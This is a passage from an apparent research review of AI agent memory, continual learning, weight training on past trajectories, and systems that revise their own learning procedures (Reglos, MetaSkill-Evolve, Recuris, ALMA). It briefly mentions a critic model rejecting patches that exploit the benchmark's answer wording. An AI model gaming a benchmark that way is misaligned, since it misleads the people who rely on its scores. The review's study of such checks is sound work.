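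The control is a copy of the agent whose memory the researchers wipe before every puzzle. After the stream, both versions attempt 100 new grids with familiar rules and 100 puzzles with unfamiliar rules. The table shows the share of spending that each kind of memory saved on the familiar rules, compared with the same method without memory. Prime-agent is an agent harness that maintains its own notes.

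| What the agent kept | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever prime-agent chose to save | −1% | 25% |
| Every demonstration it had paid for | 37% | 44% |
| A checked program for each puzzle, saved automatically | 65% | 81% |
| Prime-agent's notes, with instructions to save checked programs | 3% | 74% |

Saving the demonstrations and showing them again requires no judgement, yet it beat prime-agent's own notes with both models. GLM also improved only modestly with experience. Once it had met every rule, an agent with perfect memory would have used none of its budget, but GLM used 13.6% on each puzzle it solved, compared with 17.5% when the researchers wiped its memory.

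Clear instructions made a great difference to GLM but almost none to Qwen, a smaller model. With GPT-6 Luna, three harnesses showed no measurable saving from their own notes, but saved 62% to 72% on familiar rules when told to write, check and reuse programs. Prime-agent may have been disadvantaged because its stored Python skills failed to load in these runs.

On the unfamiliar rules, no form of notes or stored programs gave a measurable saving, and only training the model's weights helped. Of these tests, this one comes closest to testing for recursive improvement, because an agent that had become better at learning should have worked out a new rule with fewer demonstrations or mistakes, even with nothing specific to remember. After 200 puzzles, the agents with notes or stored programs had collected solutions but were no better at finding new ones.

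### Learning curves in six kinds of work

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses more realistic work. Its six tasks include fixing issues in one codebase, forecasting furniture sales and playing poker against a predictable opponent. Each task is a sequence of 12 to 120 related problems with a hidden pattern that the agent can discover. For example, in the database task, which Anthropic used for its memory experiments, some prices are in cents and others in dollars. Halfway through, the database changes, and the agent has to discard part of what it learned.

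Their main measure is the gain as a share of the room for improvement:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{S_{\text{on}} - S_{\text{off}}}{S_{\text{max}} - S_{\text{off}}}$$

Normalised gain is an agent's improvement divided by the most it could have improved. If an agent scores 40% without its earlier experience and 55% with it, and the maximum score is 100%, its normalised gain is 15/60, or 25%. This allows comparison between tasks where the agent starts badly and tasks where it starts well.

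The simplest system kept the whole history of earlier problems in the context window. Another gave the model a notepad to edit. The others included Mem0, which extracts and retrieves short facts, and ACE, the itemised editing method from *Agentic Context Engineering*. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems in late November 2026, with some revised figures.

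| System | Model | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% |

Asawa and colleagues concluded that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The current figures support this less clearly, because Mem0 is now ahead of the full history with GPT-5.4. Still, no system beats the full history by much, and ACE did far worse while costing more than any other system.

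Keeping the full history is in-context learning, which a personal agent can't rely on once a session ends. Claude Code also ran each sequence as a single conversation, condensing it when necessary. The best results here therefore show that models can learn from experience while it remains in context. The notepad, Mem0 and ACE are closer to memory that would survive between sessions.

The learning curves for Sonnet 4.6 with its full history differ greatly between tasks. In sales forecasting, the score rose by the third problem and then stayed level. In a radio monitoring task, it climbed steadily over 90 scans as the agent built up a map of transmitters, some of which fell silent for long periods. In poker, the codebase and a set of medical studies, experience made little difference, and the curves with and without it almost overlapped.

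The leaderboard has no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's own experiments with the database task suggest that later models keep better notes, but this is only one of the six tasks, and Epoch AI's card game showed no such progress between earlier generations of models.

### Large gains with older models

The most favourable results come from *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025), which turned ten existing datasets into streams of tasks and compared more than ten memory methods. Its own method, ReMem, lets the agent reorganise and prune its memory while it works on a task.

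In four simulated environments, including household chores and science experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average success rate was 24% with the basic agent and 78% with ReMem. ReAct, in which the agent reasons before each action but stores no procedures, scored 57%. ReMem also reasons between actions, so much of its improvement over the basic agent came from that reasoning, and its 21-point lead over ReAct is a fairer estimate of what its memory added. On exam questions and single-step tool use, the same model's score rose only from 54% to 58%.

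Memory helped most where tasks resembled one another. Wei and colleagues found that the similarity of tasks within a dataset correlated with the improvement from ReMem, at 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Household chores repeat the same few patterns, whereas solving one competition maths problem rarely helps with the next.

They also tested task order, and their result seems at odds with the Salesforce study. ReMem averaged 77% across two environments when tasks went from easy to hard and 81% when they went from hard to easy. Wei and colleagues suggest that lessons from hard tasks transfer better. Starting with easy tasks therefore isn't always an advantage, and which order works better may depend on how the agent uses its failures.

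Storing failed attempts as well as successes in memory affected the simpler methods. With Claude in the same two environments, ExpRAG, which retrieves similar past tasks as examples, fell from 60% to 52%. ReMem rose from 77% to 81%, perhaps because it could discard unhelpful attempts. With Gemini, both methods did worse.

### Why the results disagree

| Test | Result with memory | What past work could offer | How the agent learned |
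|---|---|---|---|
| PAST-Bench | Clear gains for all seven models with Hermes | A fact or method that later tasks were built to need | Mostly from direct statements and corrections |
| Salesforce retest | No reliable gain, and losses on shuffled WebArena | Methods for varied web tasks | From success or failure |
| Continual-ARC | Little gain without instructions on what to save | The exact rule, with new grids | From right or wrong, plus paid demonstrations |
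| Continual Learning Bench | At best about a quarter of the possible gain | A hidden pattern shared by the whole sequence | From scores, errors and other results |
| Evo-Memory | Large gains in simulated environments | Similar tasks | From whether each answer was right |

Model strength explains part of the difference, though a stronger model can benefit either less or more from past work. It has less need for advice on anything it can work out for itself, such as how to search a shopping site, which is probably why Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank lost their advantage with GPT-5-mini. However, a model can't work out from general ability alone that outside observers mustn't receive a particular note. In PAST-Bench, GPT-5.4 had both the highest score with memory on and the largest gap between its scores with and without memory. A stronger model can also make better use of what it has,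 as GLM did with the instructions for saving programs.

Repetition also matters, but only if the agent saves the part that will repeat and can find it again. PAST-Bench builds its later tasks around information from earlier ones, so memory is almost certain to be relevant. On WebArena, a lesson from an earlier task may not apply, and a poorly matched one can do harm. Continual-ARC has more exact repetition than either, yet most harnesses gained little from their own notes. With GPT-6 Luna, Hermes saved only general advice, while prime-agent and OpenClaw carried no solutions into later sessions. With GLM, prime-agent recorded a rule for every puzzle but usually failed to load it when the puzzle returned.

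The kind of feedback may matter most. An agent only has to write down a fact that a user states or corrects, but if it learns only that a task failed, it has to guess why, and the guess it saves may be wrong. This fits the PAST-Bench results, in which recalling facts improved about three times as much as reusing procedures. It also suggests that the expense agent should handle the breakfast rule well, because finance's rejection message includes the reason. There is much less evidence that writing hotel reports would make the agent better at an unfamiliar kind of form.

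Processing past work more heavily didn't reliably help. Stored demonstrations beat prime-agent's own notes on the puzzles, and ExpRAG beat most of the more complex methods in Wei and colleagues' simulated environments. In the Salesforce tests on customer-management software, an agent that reread past trajectories completed 33.2% of tasks, compared with 31.1% for ReasoningBank and 29.7% with no memory. He and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared elaborate memory systems with plain retrieval.

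### How long the tests last

VisualWebArena is the longest of these streams, with 910 tasks, followed by WebArena with 812. Continual-ARC has 200 puzzles, and the sequences in Continual Learning Bench have at most 120 problems. PAST-Bench scenarios have only seven to nine episodes each, so they show that memory helps later tasks but not whether the benefit is still growing after a hundred episodes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which draws on office work from 89 professional roles, has 120 sequences of five levels each.

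A user who gives an agent five tasks a day would take about eight months to reach 812 tasks. A simulated agent finishes them far faster, and running WebArena once with GPT-5-mini and no memory costs around $25. But the simulation leaves out much of what happens over those months. Real users change jobs, forget what they asked for, and stop correcting mistakes they have learned to work around.

None of these tests follows real users for months. All of PAST-Bench's tasks are synthetic, and Xue and colleagues list longer sequences and scenarios drawn from real interactions as future work. They also want to test whether experience from one kind of task interferes with another, which is a daily risk for an agent that uses the same memory for expenses, email and travel.

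A trial with one user could switch memory off for a random half of tasks. If about half of all tasks succeed, the number needed in each condition for a gap of size *d* to reach two standard errors is roughly

$$n = \frac{2}{d^2}$$

Detecting a 20-point gap would take about 50 tasks with memory and 50 without. Detecting a five-point gap would take 800 of each. At five tasks a day, that is more than a year of work, half of it using an agent without memory, and the provider would probably replace the model before the trial ended. One person therefore has almost no way to measure small improvements. A company could get an answer much sooner by combining results from many users, but that answer would be an average over people whose work varies widely in how repetitive it is.

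## Moving past work into the model's weights

In almost every system described so far, the language model stays frozen and the harness stores what the agent learns. An alternative is to train the model's weights, which was the only approach that helped with unfamiliar rules in the Continual-ARC puzzles.

### From a trajectory to new weights

For the expense agent, the process might work like this:

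1. Choose trajectories that show good work, such as 50 reports that finance accepted.
2. Turn them into examples to imitate, or into practice tasks with a reward.
3. Train a copy of the model.
4. Test the copy on reports kept out of the training, and on unrelated work such as email.
5. Replace the old model if the copy does better on reports and no worse elsewhere.

Choosing the trajectories matters even more when training the model than when writing notes. If finance accepted a report with a wrong figure, the model learns the error, and nobody can later find it in the weights and delete it.

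Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce recorded outputs. The model receives the input *x* from an example, and training adjusts the weights to make each token *y* of the recorded output more likely, by reducing this loss:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The model learns whatever the record contains, including wasted steps, so developers filter the examples before training. Liu and colleagues describe STaR, an early method in which a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, filters the attempts and trains on those that remain.

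Reinforcement learning doesn't need a recorded answer. The model attempts a task, and a scoring rule gives the attempt a reward. In a common version called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and training favours those that beat the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one of four attempts at the Berlin report succeeds, training makes the steps in that attempt more likely and the steps in the other three less likely. If all four fail, they score the same and the model learns nothing. The agent also can't submit the same report to finance four times, so it would need a practice copy of the portal.

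LoRA makes either kind of training cheaper. It freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they have about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. A provider can therefore keep one large model for all users and a small add-on for each user.

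Training can teach the model the contents of its history, such as the rule about breakfast. It can also teach the model to use its notes well, such as by opening the finance rules before it submits a report. Showing that each worked requires different evidence, because a model can become much better at reading notes without remembering anything in them.

### Training an agent to use its notes

Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) reports experiments on using notes. Engram gave an agent a fixed set of notes and trained it with GRPO and LoRA. A separate agent, running Claude Sonnet and Haiku, had written the notes, and the agent in training could only read them. Engram trained and tested the agent on three collections of company material:

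| Collection | Contents | Model trained |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey C&H | About 100 million tokens of files from an invented law firm | Qwen 3.8 27B |
| Hex Shorelane Commerce | The sales data of an invented office-supplies business, with inconsistent names and definitions | GLM-5.3-Flash |
| Engram Internal | Engram's own Notion pages from October 2026 | Qwen 3.8 27B |

The reward combined accuracy with a penalty for cost. In outline:

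$$r = \text{accuracy} - \lambda \cdot \text{cost}$$

A higher λ produces an agent that reads less and may give up some accuracy. The training tasks were different from the test tasks.

Training raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points over an untrained agent that had the same notes and an automatically optimised prompt. The trained models also beat much larger commercial models that had the same notes.

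Training cost roughly 5% to 30% as much as building the notes. The trained models were also cheaper per question than commercial models of similar accuracy. Engram calculates that the training pays for itself within days, but that depends on how many questions people ask. A law firm might ask thousands in a week, while one person with an expense agent might take years to recover the cost.

The most useful result for a personal agent is that a model trained once on the first version of the notes still beat an untrained one after 23 million tokens of edits, though its lead may have shrunk. Engram attributes this to the model having learned general strategies, such as which notes to read and when to check them against the original files. An expense agent that had learned these strategies would not need retraining when finance changed its form in May, because the new rule would be in the notes.

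Engram has a commercial interest in these results. It has raised $98 million and has early partnerships with Microsoft, Notion and Harvey, according to Quartz (2026). Harvey also published the law firm test. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes the founders' premise as putting a team's knowledge directly into the weights. The November experiment supports a more modest claim, since the agent kept its notes and learned to use them.

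Engram's agent also never learned to write notes. Liu and colleagues list two systems, Memory-R1 and AgeMem, that train a model to make decisions about storing and updating memories as well as retrieving them. Meta's Self-Improving Memory also trains weights, but as part of an attempt to improve the learning procedure itself.

### Learning from a user's replies

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on its conversations with users. The user's agent sends each request to a server that runs the model, and the server uses whatever happens next as feedback. If the user replies, "Breakfast goes on its own line," that reply contains both a judgement of the model's response and a correction.

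A second model, the judge, rates the previous response several times as good, bad or neutral, and the majority rating becomes the reward. If the reply to that response contains a useful correction, the judge separately writes it as a short hint. The system then shows the original model the same request with the hint added, which makes better tokens more likely. Training moves the model towards those probabilities without the hint. The agent keeps working during training, and the server updates the weights after every 16 samples.

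The researchers simulated three users who gave the agent schoolwork. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted marking at least 100 tokens long, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them stated their preference in the first message. The table shows how many sessions passed before the agent's first response met the user's preference three sessions in a row, averaged over the users and five trials. Cognee, like Mem0, is a text memory system.

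| Method | Users share one model | Each user has a separate model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw-RL | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

For a single user, training was no faster than keeping notes. The student's preference took 19.2 sessions to learn through training and 13.4 with Mem0. Training was clearly faster only when the users shared a model. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because the three preferences were related, but it may also be because three users fill a batch of 16 samples faster than one.

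Sharing a model worked partly because each user had a different kind of task, so the request was enough to determine which preference applied. But two employees whose finance departments had opposite rules about breakfast would send almost identical requests. A shared model would need other information, such as a note, to distinguish them.

The tests used a model with only four billion parameters, and all three preferences concerned style. A stronger model would probably follow a saved note about style almost immediately, which would make it harder for training to match the note's results. The session counts also don't measure whether the model got worse at anything else.

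### A sleep phase for models

Google has worked more directly on teaching a model new material. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from October 2026, introduces a phase in which the model stops taking in text and stores what it has recently learned in its weights. Anthropic's dreaming rewrites notes instead.

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, describe a model whose blocks of weights update at different rates. A fast block adapts to recent text but soon overwrites what it learned. Before each overwrite, the model does the following:

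1. It works out the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to a slower block.
3. It trains only those new weights, until the updated model behaves like the model before the update.
4. It applies the update and clears the fast block's own earlier additions to make room.

In a second stage, also called dreaming, the model writes several practice texts based on what it has just read, and a separate copy of the model trains on each one. The model earns a reward for texts that improve a copy's performance, so it learns to write more useful ones.

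One test measured how well a model answered questions about passages it had trained on when those passages were no longer in its prompt. In SEAL, an earlier method, a model writes its own training text.

| Training | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without practice texts | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
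| Full sleep process | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Plain fine-tuning taught the model almost nothing it could use. Training an expense agent on its raw logs might therefore not teach it the rule about breakfast, even if the logs contained it. Practice texts helped much more, but the model still got more than half the questions wrong. An agent that could search for the passage would presumably do far better.

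Dreaming comes close to improving the process that improves the model, because the model gets better at writing its own study material. But these scores come from one round of learning, so they don't show whether later rounds go faster.

The sleep process did better at preventing forgetting. In another test, a model studied two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With three levels of consolidation, it translated both almost as well as when it had studied each alone. A model trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning did worse on at least one of the languages than a model that only had the material in its context window. None of these tests used a record of an agent's work for one person.

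Some designs with the same name solve a different problem. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) describes Lee and colleagues' method, in which a model makes extra passes over recent text, stores it in fast-changing weights and then clears it from the context window. In synthetic tests, this helped the model answer questions about the cleared text. The method is closer to compaction than to a lasting memory of a user's work.

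### Whether Hermes trains on its own history

Hermes has most of the parts needed to train a smaller model on past work. Nous Research's *Trajectory Format* explains that Hermes can save conversations as training data, with successful ones in one file and failed or interrupted ones in another. Nous Research's *RL Training* describes a built-in pipeline that uses GRPO and LoRA.

However, that pipeline trains on environments, which are programs that set tasks, such as maths problems, and score the results. A user's old expense reports don't come with a scoring program. Hermes can also produce training data by running a prepared list of prompts, according to Nous Research's *Batch Processing*, but those prompts need not come from a user's history.

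Nous Research's *The agent that grows with you* attributes the growth in its title to saved memories and skill documents, and lists trajectory export and reinforcement learning separately as research features. A user could export a work history and train a small model on it, but Hermes does not do this in ordinary use.

Lambda's *Creating highly efficient agents* describes a related effort to train small models that could run Hermes on a home computer. The training examples, 450 million tokens in total, come from three large open models. These examples could teach a small model to use tools, but not what a particular user's finance department wants.

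### Weights compared with text

| | Text memory | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Writing notes and rereading them | Training, testing and running a custom model |
| When a lesson takes effect | The next session | After enough examples and a training run |
| Older abilities | The model keeps them, though bad notes can mislead it | The model can lose some |
| Deleting one user's data | Delete the notes and every copy | Delete that user's add-on, or retrain a shared model |
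| Inspection | Read the notes | Test the model's behaviour |
| New base model | The notes still work | Train again from saved records |

Wang and colleagues point out that training avoids the cost of loading notes into every session. For one person, that saving may be small. An agent that loads 6,000 tokens of notes in five sessions a day, with ten steps in each, rereads about 110 million tokens a year. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million for text the model has just read, that costs $11, so training would have to be very cheap to pay for itself through this saving.

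Training can damage old abilities even when the new material is closely related to them. In tests by Behrouz and colleagues, fine-tuning a small model on mathematical reasoning lowered its score on one maths competition from 49.8% to 47.3% but raised its score on another from 34.5% to 36.1%. With LoRA, the original weights stay intact, so removing the add-on restores the old model, but it also removes everything useful the add-on contained.

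Deletion is easiest when each user has a separate add-on, because the provider can delete the whole file along with the records used to train it. To remove a single fact, the provider would have to train a new add-on without the examples that contained it. In a shared model, removing one user's data properly means going back to a version from before that user joined and retraining on everyone else's data. Sharing a model also gave OpenClaw-RL its clear lead over text memory, so the faster way to learn makes deletion harder.

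An add-on fits only the model it was trained with. When a better base model comes out, the user has to train a new one, which is possible only if the agent kept its old trajectories. Text is easier to move. Hermes works with models from several providers, according to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, and its skills are text files in an open format that other agents can read.

Text memory can even improve with a new model, since newer models tend to use notes better, as they did in Anthropic's database experiment. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that this will continue, though it also reports that Kimi K2.5 keeps bringing up irrelevant notes. Training a small model is therefore worth the cost only if its lead over the next general model with the same notes lasts long enough.

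### What to train and what to write down

Text is better for private facts, rules that change, rare tasks and anything the user may want to check or delete. The breakfast rule fits every category except rare tasks. It takes one sentence to write, and finance could reverse it next month. Training is better for behaviour that recurs constantly, changes slowly and is hard to put into words, such as a writing style or a sense of which note to open. It needs many examples and a reliable way to score them, so a company with thousands of similar questions has a stronger case for it than one person does.

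Some work needs neither. A script can subtract breakfast from the hotel bill without any model learning to do it.

An agent can also combine the two approaches. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes MetaClaw, which improves a model and a library of skills together. For the expense agent, it would be sensible to use many users' practice tasks to train the habit of checking the finance rules, and to keep each user's actual rules in text. The trained model would then contain no one's hotel bills, and a user who changed jobs could replace the rules without retraining the model.

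## Improving the procedure that does the learning

Whether it keeps its lessons in text or in weights, an agent needs a procedure for choosing what to save, finding it later and checking whether it helped. In most of the systems described so far, people wrote this procedure and it never changed. Improvement becomes recursive when the agent also uses its experience to revise the procedure, and the revised procedure then produces better revisions.

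### Rules for learning that change

Suppose the expense agent has stored 30 lessons and titled each one after the trip it came from. The breakfast rule is under "Lyon, October", so a search for hotel invoices often misses it. The agent checks its logs and finds that it opened only six of the 30 lessons in time to use them. It then changes its saving rule to title each new lesson after the field it concerns on the finance form. The next 30 lessons are easier to find, so the agent learns more from the same number of rejected reports.

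The agent now learns better, but it may be no better at finding faults in how it learns. A separate review procedure found the bad titles in the logs and rated the new rule as an improvement. If that procedure stays the same, the next fault will take just as long to find. For the self-improvement to be recursive, the agent would have to improve its reviews too, for example by checking every week which lessons it never opened.

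The worker writes expense reports, the learner improves the memory by turning past reports into lessons, and the reviser improves the learner. One language model can fill all three roles under different instructions. Most systems described as recursive have a reviser that people wrote and that never changes.

### From proofs to trials

*MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to I. J. Good's 1965 essay on ultraintelligent machines and to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003). The Gödel machine is a design for a program that may rewrite its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. That condition is very strict. For example, nobody knows how to prove that rewording an instruction will make a language model write better expense reports.

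Later systems test changes to their code instead of proving that the changes will help. STOP (2023) starts with a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs, then runs that program on its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) keeps a collection of coding agents that rewrite their own code, and scores each new version on programming tasks. Testing a change is far easier than proving that it will help, but a test only shows that the change helped on the tasks tested.

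### Reglos

*Reglos* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, November 2026) uses trials to improve a personal assistant's memory. The system has two loops. One updates each user's memory as that user talks. The other changes the harness that turns memory into context, and each change applies to all users.

The memory loop works as follows:

1. The system masks secrets such as card numbers, and a model extracts facts, commitments and requests to forget from new messages.
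2. The model compares each item with the stored facts and labels it as new, already known, a replacement or an extra detail.
3. The system adds the item to a record that it never overwrites, with two dates for each fact. A request to forget retires the matching facts and stays in the record as a rule against using them.
4. Every night, the system summarises the day's sessions and rewrites the user's profile from the facts that still hold.

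The harness loop uses PersonaMem-v2, a test with multiple-choice questions about what suits a particular user:

1. Qwen3.8-27B, a frozen model, answers validation questions with the current harness, and the system keeps traces of the failures.
2. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, reads the raw traces and writes a patch.
3. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, groups the same failures independently. It rejects any patch that exploits the benchmark, for example by relying on how the answer options are worded.
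4. A fixed evaluator scores the patch. In the later stage of the work, a patch replaces the current harness only if it improves answers for the validation users and does no worse on two other memory tests.
5. The researchers score the accepted harness once on test users whom the loop has never seen.

The first change that the loop accepted corrected a faulty rule for learning. When a user wrote "please forget that I take sertraline", the system saved the drug as an especially important fact, because under its instructions the message counted as a request to remember something. Before the patch, the system failed all nine development questions of this kind. Afterward, it answered eight of the nine correctly, and 12 of 14 on a separate set. The patch applies to every later request to forget, from any user.

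Four changes to the harness followed. The table gives accuracy on 1,317 validation questions.

| Accepted change | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, after the fix for forgetting | 54.2% | |
| Show the requests to forget, with rules for using memory | 57.1% | +2.9 |
| Search memory once for each answer option | 56.4% | −0.7 |
| Treat memory as incomplete and keep sensitive details private | 60.2% | +3.8 |
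| Search with the words that distinguish each option, and add raw excerpts | 60.7% | +0.5 |

One accepted change lowered the score. At this stage, the evaluator used small sets of questions and accepted any change that did not lower the score on them. Gains and losses of less than a point could also be due to chance, even with 1,317 questions.

A later patch added a retriever, a small model that finds the conversation in which a user stated a preference. The researchers trained it on 13,040 examples from 631 other users. The patch raised accuracy from 64.5% to 69.6% on the validation questions used to select it, and from 63.4% to 67.7% on the 5,000 test questions. Most of the gain therefore carried over to people whose failures the loop had never examined, which is the most convincing part of the study.

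But the gain depends on the test being multiple-choice. One part of the patch compares each answer option with the user's requests to forget things and with details about other people. Without that part, validation accuracy was 63.4%, slightly lower than before the patch. In an ordinary conversation, the user doesn't supply four possible replies, so the assistant would have to draft several itself to benefit in the same way. The patch also lowered accuracy on questions about private data from 91.8% to 88.1% and added 4.5 model calls per question.

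In Reglos, the task model, coding agent, critic and evaluator never change. People choose the goal, divide up the questions, write the rule for accepting patches and decide when to stop. The system therefore improves its learner but not its reviser, which will get better only if Anthropic or OpenAI releases a better model.

Most of the researchers work at Reglos AI, which uses the same memory service in its own app, so they have a commercial interest in the results. The company is also better placed than any user to run the harness loop, because testing one patch on 744 validation questions takes about 6.2 million prompt tokens and requires known correct answers. The app already records when users correct, delete or restore a memory, and Yang and colleagues plan to use those events as failure traces.

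### Other systems that revise how agents learn

MetaSkill-Evolve also lets the agent revise its own learning procedure. The agent has one skill file for doing the task and five for improving that skill. These five describe how to diagnose a failure, which earlier edits to consult, how many new versions to try, what edit to propose and how to write it.

The system uses one frozen model, Gemma-4 31B, for every step. In each iteration, it finds the skill's worst result in a batch of training tasks, follows the five files to produce up to three edited skills, and scores each on validation tasks. An edited skill can be the starting point for later edits only if it scores higher than the skill it was edited from. After every second iteration, the system applies the same procedure to the five files themselves, using a record of its recent edits and how much they helped instead of a failed task.

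Wang and colleagues measure how good a set of improvement files is by the average gain from its edits:

$$P = \frac{(U_1 - U_0) + \dots + (U_K - U_0)}{K}$$

Here *U*₀ is the score of the current skill, and the other *U* values are the scores of its *K* edited versions. The system uses *P* to help choose which version to build on. A skill with a mediocre score may be worth pursuing if edits keep improving it.

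The table gives accuracy on tasks kept out of the process. OfficeQA has questions about office documents, and SealQA has questions that require searching.

| Setup | OfficeQA | SealQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 31.8% | 29.2% | 92.3% |
| Fixed skill written by people | 36.1% | 29.4% | 90.4% |
| Only the skill improves | 48.9% | 37.2% | 92.3% |
| The skill and the improvement files both change | 55.3% | 45.3% | 94.2% |

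*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Recuris, which revises four parts of an agent's memory: its stored skills, its way of tracking unfinished goals, the rules for when a skill enters the context window, and the checks that a goal is complete. A fixed coding agent reads the traces of failed tasks, decides which part was at fault and edits only that part. Recuris keeps an edit only if it fixes the failed task without lowering performance too much on a separate set of development tasks.

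Finding the faulty part is hard. The researchers deliberately broke one of three parts and asked a model to identify it. The model was right 13.0% of the time when it saw only the outcome, 37.0% when it saw an ordinary trajectory, and 64.8% when it saw a trace that also showed the tracked goals and the skills in use. Always naming the same part would have been right 33.3% of the time.

Tracking goals mattered more than the stored skills. On retail customer-service tasks, the agent completed 58.1% without Recuris, 83.6% with all of Recuris, and 82.0% with Recuris but without the stored skills.

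*Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026) presents ALMA, a system that lets an agent redesign memory from scratch. GPT-5 writes the design as Python code, with one function for saving experience and another for retrieving it. To score the design, ALMA has a fixed agent collect experience on half of a set of tasks, then tests how well the agent does on the other half with that experience in memory. The score therefore measures how much the design helps the agent learn.

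ALMA keeps every memory design it has evaluated, including poor ones, and picks several to build on, favoring those that scored well or have rarely been tried. The memory it found raised GPT-5-mini's success rate on ALFWorld to 87.1%, compared with 77.1% for the memory found by a version that always built on the best design. After 11 rounds and 43 designs, the best designs for household tasks stored room layouts and object locations, while the best for puzzles stored general strategies.

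According to Yang and colleagues, the model that does the tasks in Meta's Self-Improving Memory also rewrites two prompts, one for what to load from memory before a task and one for what to store afterwards. The model is then fine-tuned on trajectories it produced with the new prompts. Because the fine-tuned model does the next rewrite, this is the only design here in which the reviser's weights change too. But the training examples are tasks, not rewrites, so the model could get better at tasks without getting better at revising its prompts.

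| System | What it revises | What stays fixed | Test for accepting a change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reglos | The harness, and once the rules for saving facts | Task model, coding agent, critic, evaluator | Helps validation users and does no harm on two other tests | 63.4% to 67.7% on unseen users, from one patch |
| MetaSkill-Evolve | A skill and the five files that improve it | Model, and the order of the five steps | A skill must beat its parent; edits to the five files take effect untested | 48.9% to 55.3% on OfficeQA, compared with revising only the skill |
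| Recuris | Skills, goal tracking, timing and checks | Task model, coding agent, acceptance test | Fixes the failed task without too much harm elsewhere | 54.1% to 71.5% on unseen retail tasks, at its best |
| ALMA | The whole memory design | GPT-5 as designer, and the agent that does the tasks | None for keeping a design; the best scorer goes into use | 41.1% to 53.9% across four benchmarks, compared with no memory |

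### A test for recursion

None of those results shows on its own that an improver has become better at improving. A revised improver usually comes with an agent that has already improved, and the two effects are hard to separate. A direct test would start the original improver and the revised one from the same agent, give them the same budget and compare the gains:

$$\rho = \frac{S(I_1(A)) - S(A)}{S(I_0(A)) - S(A)}$$

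*A* is the starting agent, *S* is its score on new tasks, *I*₀ is the original improver, and *I*₁ is the revised one. If ρ is greater than 1, the revised improver is better.

For the expense agent, the test could use rejection emails from a company that neither version has worked for. Each version reads the same ten emails with the same token limit, then writes 20 reports. If finance would accept 8 of the 20 without lessons, 12 with lessons from the old rules and 14 with lessons from the new ones, ρ is (14 − 8)/(12 − 8), or 1.5. The test uses a new company because the revised rules might otherwise contain the answers. An instruction such as "always record where breakfast goes" would look like better note-taking at the old company, but it's partly a saved lesson.

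MetaSkill-Evolve comes closest to running this test on an improver that revises itself. Both versions in its comparison start from the same skill but have different budgets. The version with fixed improvement files tries one edit per iteration, while the full version can try up to three and can also borrow ideas from other branches of the search.

A further experiment suggests that this difference matters. When Wang and colleagues stopped the full version from borrowing, its score on OfficeQA fell to 39.8%, well below the 48.9% of the version with fixed files. On SealQA it scored 41.4%, above the fixed version's 37.2%, and on ALFWorld the two tied. The evidence that revising the five files helped is therefore mixed. A fairer test would freeze the final five files and compare them with the original five, starting both from the first skill and allowing the same number of edits.

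ALMA ran a version of the test, but on the learner. It compared its memory designs with four made by people, using the same agent and tasks. With GPT-5-mini, ALMA's designs averaged 53.9%, while the best human-made design, which retrieves similar past trajectories, averaged 48.6%. In ALFWorld tests that varied the amount of experience, the agent using ALMA's designs also reached a higher score from fewer past tasks. These results are good evidence that an automated search can find a better way to learn. They don't show recursion, because GPT-5, which designed the memories, never used them itself and kept designing in the same way.

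Recuris compared two improvers under the same conditions, which is the right way to test whether a revised improver is better than the original. Yu and colleagues built the coding agent that does the improving on both Claude Code and DeepSeek Harness, and gave both versions the same failures and the same rules for accepting edits. The results differed by 1.45 points, less than the noise between runs. But people had built both versions, so the test compared two designs rather than an original and its revision. Reglos did not make that comparison either, because its reviser never changes.

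### How gains add up

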